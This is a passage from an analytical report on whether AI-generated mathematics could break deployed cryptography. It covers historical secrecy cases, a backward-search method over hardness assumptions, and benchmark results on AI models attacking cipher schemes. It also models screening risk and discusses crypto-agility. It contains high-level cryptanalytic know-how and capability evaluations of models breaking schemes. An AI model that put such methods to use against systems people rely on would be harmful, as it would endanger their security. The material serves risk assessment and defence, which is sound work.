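Older cases suggest that secrecy can provide time to prepare, though how much varies. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out the essentials of RSA in 1973, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman found it independently four years later. By 1974, IBM's researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful technique for attacking ciphers, and they kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Biham and Shamir published it in 1990. Sixteen years would be more than enough for today's companies, which expect to replace their own systems in well under a year. But a similar secret might not last as long now, because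 far more people work on cryptography than in the 1970s, and they have AI.

The IBM case also supports Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery. IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret but used it to strengthen the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard. If its researchers had stopped looking for attacks, the standard would probably have been weaker. But the secrecy harmed designers elsewhere, who went on building ciphers without knowing about the technique. Merkle was one of them, and Biham and Shamir used it to break his cipher Khafre.

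A small team working with the NSA would have the same strengths and weaknesses. It could protect the systems its members knew about, but everyone else would keep trusting mathematics that the team had already found inadequate. It would also lack the outside reviewers who checked the lattice papers.

The companies' other precautions involve a similar trade-off. They are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This should hinder criminals, but it may also hinder independent researchers who want to test a standard before people adopt it. Peikert wants the companies to give academic cryptographers their strongest models and enough computing time to use them. The companies could do both if they can tell the academics from the criminals, but they would then be deciding who may review the cryptography that everyone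 uses.

### Nobody reports screening the rest of mathematics

In each of the 2026 reviews, the people involved started with a named system, such as HAWK, AES or ML-KEM, and asked whether anyone could recover a key or forge a signature with less work than before. This is the easiest kind of review, because reviewers know which danger they are looking for and can work backwards from it. Success at it is weak evidence that a reviewer could take an arbitrary theorem about curves or graphs and see which systems it threatens.

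No AI developer appears to have reported checking its general mathematical releases in that way. In their December statement, OpenAI and Anthropic say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. Those tests show what a model can do when somebody asks it to attack a cipher, but not what follows from the hundreds of theorems it has proved about other things.

In the article that Digi24 relays, which appeared shortly after the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard found it conspicuous that the large volume of AI-produced mathematics included no papers related to encryption. He thought it likely that the companies were hiding such papers or selling them to the government.

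He was at least partly right. Within days the companies confirmed that they had found weaknesses and restricted access to them. They had told the government, but nothing public suggests that they had sold it anything. It is unclear whether they removed encryption papers from the general releases. The weaknesses came from separate tests, and the models may never have been given encryption problems when they produced the results in those releases.

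Even if the companies did filter their releases, a filter that removed papers about encryption would miss papers on other subjects that could help break it. It could easily have passed OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which led to the new attacks on structured lattices mentioned earlier. CIRG mentions these attacks only in a footnote and doesn't suggest that they endanger any system in use. They are still the clearest case from 2026 of a general theorem leading to an attack on cryptography, and they followed OpenAI's announcement within five weeks. There is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI had looked for such a use beforehand.

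## What does a partial review show, and is it enough?

People usually judge the risks of publishing a chemistry textbook or selling a new kind of glue well enough, even though nobody has worked out every consequence of either. The argument that reviewers of mathematics can't be trusted because they can't check everything proves too much, because it would also imply that nobody can be trusted to judge the risks of any knowledge.

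The objection shows that reviewers shouldn't have to check every consequence of a theorem before publication. But it doesn't show that a clean review of a theorem is as good evidence of safety as a clean inspection of a bridge.

### Certificates and evidence

Evidence can make a hazardous consequence of a theorem less likely, but only a certificate establishes that there is none. Undecidability and the effort of searching are obstacles to certificates, but people manage without certificates in most of life. Engineers inspect a bridge without proving that it will never fall, and a good inspection lowers the chance that it will.

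A review of a theorem can do the same. Suppose one theorem in a thousand is dangerous, and a review catches 86 per cent of the dangerous ones and never raises a false alarm. Out of a million theorems, 1,000 are dangerous. The review catches 860 and passes the other 140, along with 999,000 harmless ones. A theorem that passes therefore has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being dangerous, a seventh of what it was before.

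This calculation needs two numbers: how common dangerous cases are, and what share of them the review catches. Bridge inspectors can estimate both, because people notice when a bridge falls and investigate the cause. Nobody has comparable records for theorems, and an attacker who secretly exploits a theorem will keep that use out of any future record. A published theorem also can't be recalled the way a car maker recalls a faulty model.

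### Searching backwards from known targets

The best partial method starts from the harm and works back towards the theorem. Deployed cryptography rests on hardness assumptions, which are beliefs that nobody can feasibly solve certain problems. There are far fewer of these than there are theorems, so a reviewer can go through them one by one:

1. List the systems in use and the problem that an attacker has to solve to break each one. For RSA, the problem is factoring. For ML-KEM, it is a problem about structured lattices.
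2. Record the cost of the best known attack at the key sizes that people use.
3. Add known results of the form "if P, then the attack becomes cheaper".
4. Ask whether the new theorem T lowers any of the recorded costs or establishes any P.

HAWK shows why the third step matters. A reviewer who had listed the earlier proof that a certain lattice symmetry would help an attacker would know to look closely at any new theorem about such symmetries, even one that didn't mention signatures.

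If T does reduce the computation an attack needs, the reviewer still has to calculate by how much. As Knodel points out, weakening a hardness assumption does not necessarily break a standardized system built on it. The lattice attack of November 2026 weakened an assumption behind ML-KEM but was useless at the deployed key sizes.

Knowing the target can also shorten the search considerably. In the earlier toy model, T is 45 steps from the hazard statement h, with two options at each step, so a searcher may have to try about 35 trillion sequences. Suppose there are also two options at each step when working back from h. The reviewer can list the roughly 4 million statements that lie 22 steps forward from T and the 8 million that lie 23 steps back from h, then look for a statement on both lists. Real mathematics offers many more options at each step, and attackers can use the same method.

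A list also prompts questions that a theorem's subject would not suggest. A reviewer using it would have had to ask whether OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis affects lattices, but might still have missed the attacks that build on it. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the attacks' running time is slightly subexponential, meaning it grows a little more slowly than exponentially.

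The method is affordable. If the list had 20 assumptions, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would require 14,440 checks. At three hours each, a thousand machines could finish in under two days. At $100 to $1,000 per check, Leech and colleagues' rough price for that much computing, the total would be between $1.4 million and $14 million.

### What the list leaves out

A backward search can find only attacks on systems that somebody has listed. Infineon's formula for generating primes, for example, would have been missing from any public list. Even the owners of a system may not know what cryptography it uses. In MeriTalk, the security firm Forescout recommends that organizations keep a continuously updated inventory of their cryptography, including on specialized devices that are hard to upgrade. Anthropic also warns that many ciphers in modern systems have had less scrutiny than they deserve and may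 have important weaknesses that nobody has found.

The search also has to stop somewhere, so it can miss long derivations even when the target is on the list. SIKE was a well-known target for years before anyone connected it with Kani's theorem. A long record of resisting attack isn't conclusive either. McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, had survived for nearly 50 years when researchers published a new attack in August 2026, with some help from AI. According to AI Frontiers, preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's security thresholds.

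No list can include systems that nobody has designed yet, such as SIDH in 1997. The designers of a new system can partly make up for this by searching for published theorems that bear on the problem they want to rely on. They have only one system to check, and they can delay the system if they find something. But they have to search all of published mathematics, and SIDH's designers missed Kani's theorem.

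### How often do AI models find known attacks?

No published test measures how well anyone screens theorems for danger. The closest substitute is *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models can break a given cryptographic scheme. Its 191 tasks come mostly from four competitions that NIST held to choose new standards.

In each task, a model receives the source code of a scheme and the rules of a "security game", which define what counts as breaking the scheme. In one kind of game, the model has to forge an authenticated message. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The model has two hours to write an attack program, which the researchers then run against fresh secrets. In games that a random guess would win half the time, the attack program has to win at least 17 rounds out of 20, which guessing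 would achieve only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

People had already found practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The table shows how many of these each model broke. In the two-hour test, a scheme counted as broken if the model succeeded in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Two hours | Two hours, with a description of the known attack | Sixteen hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | not tested | not tested |
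| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 45 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 44 | 47 |

The two-hour scores range from 65 to 86 per cent, but they probably overstate how well the same models would screen theorems. The models were given the scheme to attack, while someone reviewing a theorem first has to work out which systems it might affect. Also, about 22 per cent of each model's successes came from mistakes in the code rather than flaws in the design.

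The models may also have remembered attacks from their training data, since nearly all of them are old and public. To test this, Fluri and colleagues included AIMer, a signature scheme. An efficient attack on it appeared in May 2026, after every disclosed training cutoff for the models. The attack works when someone uses the same secret with several public starting values, and it becomes harder with fewer values. The published method can succeed with 11 values. Some models succeeded with 25 or more by simpler methods, but none succeeded with 15, and none rediscovered the published method.

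In another respect, the scores may be too low. In most failed attempts, the model had found the right weakness but ran out of time before it had a working program. A reviewer who recognized the weakness could hold the result back without writing any code. For example, no model broke SIKE in two hours, even when given the paper that describes the attack, but Mythos 5 broke it after 8.9 hours in the longer test. This shows that Mythos 5 could carry out Castryck and Decru's attack, which it may well have known from training, but not that it would have connected Kani's theorem with SIKE if nobody had done so before.

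The remaining 142 schemes are a more direct test for unknown attacks, because Fluri and colleagues knew of practical attacks on only four of them. The models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength, but only two because of a flaw in the design. One was SpoC, which skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, so two queries are enough to recover the key. The other was KINDI, whose designers had published a security proof that relied on a false lemma. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported either flaw before. These finds are encouraging, but they don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the other schemes can be broken.

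Using several models helps less than one might hope, because an attack that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the others. All five models failed on three of the 49 schemes, whereas about 0.04 such failures would be expected if their misses were independent.

Detection rates also go out of date quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes, and its successor Sonnet 5 broke 37. If the older model found no flaw in a scheme, that would be weak evidence that the scheme is safe from an attacker who has the newer one, so reviewers would need to repeat their searches as models improve.

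### A worked example with assumed numbers

Suppose a company screens 722 results before release, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. Suppose also that the screening catches dangerous results at the same rate as a model broke schemes in two hours, with the weakest and strongest of the five models as two separate cases. Both assumptions are for illustration only, and the second probably overstates how often screening would catch a dangerous result.

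On average, 0.72 of the 722 results would be dangerous. If p is the chance that a result is dangerous and d is the detection rate, the chance that at least one dangerous result gets through is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))⁷²².

With p = 0.001, this comes to about 22 per cent at the lower detection rate and 10 per cent at the higher one. Without any screening it would be 51 per cent. The answer changes a great deal with p:

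| Assumed share of dangerous results | Expected number in 722 | No screening | 65% caught | 86% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.07 | 7% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.72 | 51% | 22% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.2 | over 99.9% | 92% | 64% |

Screening helps in every row, but the share of dangerous results matters more than the choice of model. Nobody knows that share, and it would be hard to find out. Even if someone could establish that all 722 results were harmless, statisticians could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the share was below about 1 in 240. At that share, the next 722 results would contain three dangerous ones on average.

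Whether a 10 per cent risk is acceptable also depends on what happens if a dangerous result gets through. Fluri and colleagues note that breaking a scheme affects every system built on it at once, and that replacing a scheme built into hardware can take years. Developers could reduce the risk by releasing less mathematics, and system owners could reduce it by making a break less damaging.

### Releasing less

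A company could keep its AI's proofs private and publish only yes-or-no answers to submitted questions. This would hide the intermediate results of long proofs such as the one for the Riemann Hypothesis. It would also prevent the AI from offering theorems that nobody asked about.

Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so a reviewer could consider each one in advance, but this soon becomes impossible as the number of answers grows. The company would also have to check the questions, because someone could use the halving method described earlier to find an RSA key from about a thousand answers. Even one answer can be dangerous. If every intelligence agency had a reliable "yes" to "is there a fast way to factor large numbers?", they would all know that the search was worth funding.

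Mathematicians would lose most of what they want from a proof. They could learn that a conjecture was true, but they couldn't check the argument or use its methods on other problems. They would have to trust the company, or an outside body that had checked the proof in private.

Confining the AI to a decidable theory, such as Tarski's theory of the real numbers, would sacrifice even more, since the Riemann Hypothesis can't be stated in that theory. And readers could still combine the permitted theorems with other mathematics.

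### Making a break less damaging

The other approach changes the deployed systems and leaves the mathematics alone. Engineers call a system crypto-agile if its owner can replace one cryptographic algorithm with another without rebuilding the rest. The consultancy Thoughtworks compares this to changing the locks in a building while keeping the doors. The approach also helps against hazards that no list includes, because reviewers don't have to predict which theorem will cause trouble.

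Owners can also combine schemes. In a hybrid key exchange, two computers run two methods and derive the final key from both results, so an attacker has to break both. If each method had a 10 per cent chance of failing within ten years and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 per cent. But if there were a 5 per cent chance that a single discovery would break both, the chance of both failing would be at least 5 per cent. Choosing schemes with "different mathematical foundations", as CIRG advises in Infosecurity Magazine, should make a shared failure less likely.

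In 2024, a researcher named Chen announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, and reviewers quickly found a fatal mistake in its ninth step. Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) considers what would have followed if nobody had found the mistake, and recommends replaceable algorithms and hybrids. An organization that had prepared by adopting both could have waited for the review without much risk, whether or not the attack worked.

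Large parts of the internet can change fairly quickly. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that by late October of that year, most human-generated traffic on its network used post-quantum encryption. Elsewhere progress is much slower. One reason, according to the security company QuSecure, quoted in MeriTalk, is that when applications and devices each come with their own cryptography, an organization has to update each one separately. AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into use. If attackers broke a major scheme every five years and replacement took fifteen, many systems would always be using a broken scheme.

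Replaceability also creates a risk, because a system that supports several algorithms may still accept an old, weak one. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many web servers into using deliberately weakened encryption from the 1990s, which the servers still supported. Owners therefore have to remove old algorithms as well as add new ones. Even then, they can't protect messages that an adversary copied before the change.

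There may also be too few alternatives to switch to. AI Frontiers considers the possibility that every problem suitable for public-key encryption will be broken, and proposes building a fallback now that would use only shared-key ciphers. Users would receive a first key in physical form, much as a SIM card carries one today, and a trusted intermediary would then supply keys for each website they visited. A single intermediary could read everything, so several providers in different countries could share the role, with any three out of five having to cooperate to produce a key.

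### What defenders lose when results stay secret

Withholding a dangerous theorem keeps it from attackers only until they find it themselves, and in the meantime most defenders don't have it either. If Fluri and colleagues had kept the flaw in KINDI to themselves, anyone thinking of using the scheme could still have relied on its false security proof.

The lattice papers were useful to defenders even though they contained a new attack, because designers can only change their plans in response to results they know about. The Block reports that three of the four papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, which lack the extra algebraic structure that makes ML-KEM efficient. After reading about the attack, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, called on researchers to find alternative foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup.

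Restrictions on AI models have a similar drawback. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work.

Reviewers who withhold everything that looks suspicious will also withhold a lot of harmless mathematics. If the screening in the worked example wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless results, it would hold back about 36 of them and, on average, 0.6 dangerous ones. Specialists could examine those 36 and release most of them later, but mathematicians could not use them until then.

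A time limit reduces these losses. HAWK's designers had several weeks to respond before Anthropic published its attack, which was enough for a scheme that nobody used. That would be far too short for a cipher built into millions of devices. But a delay long enough to replace them all might give someone else time to find the same attack.
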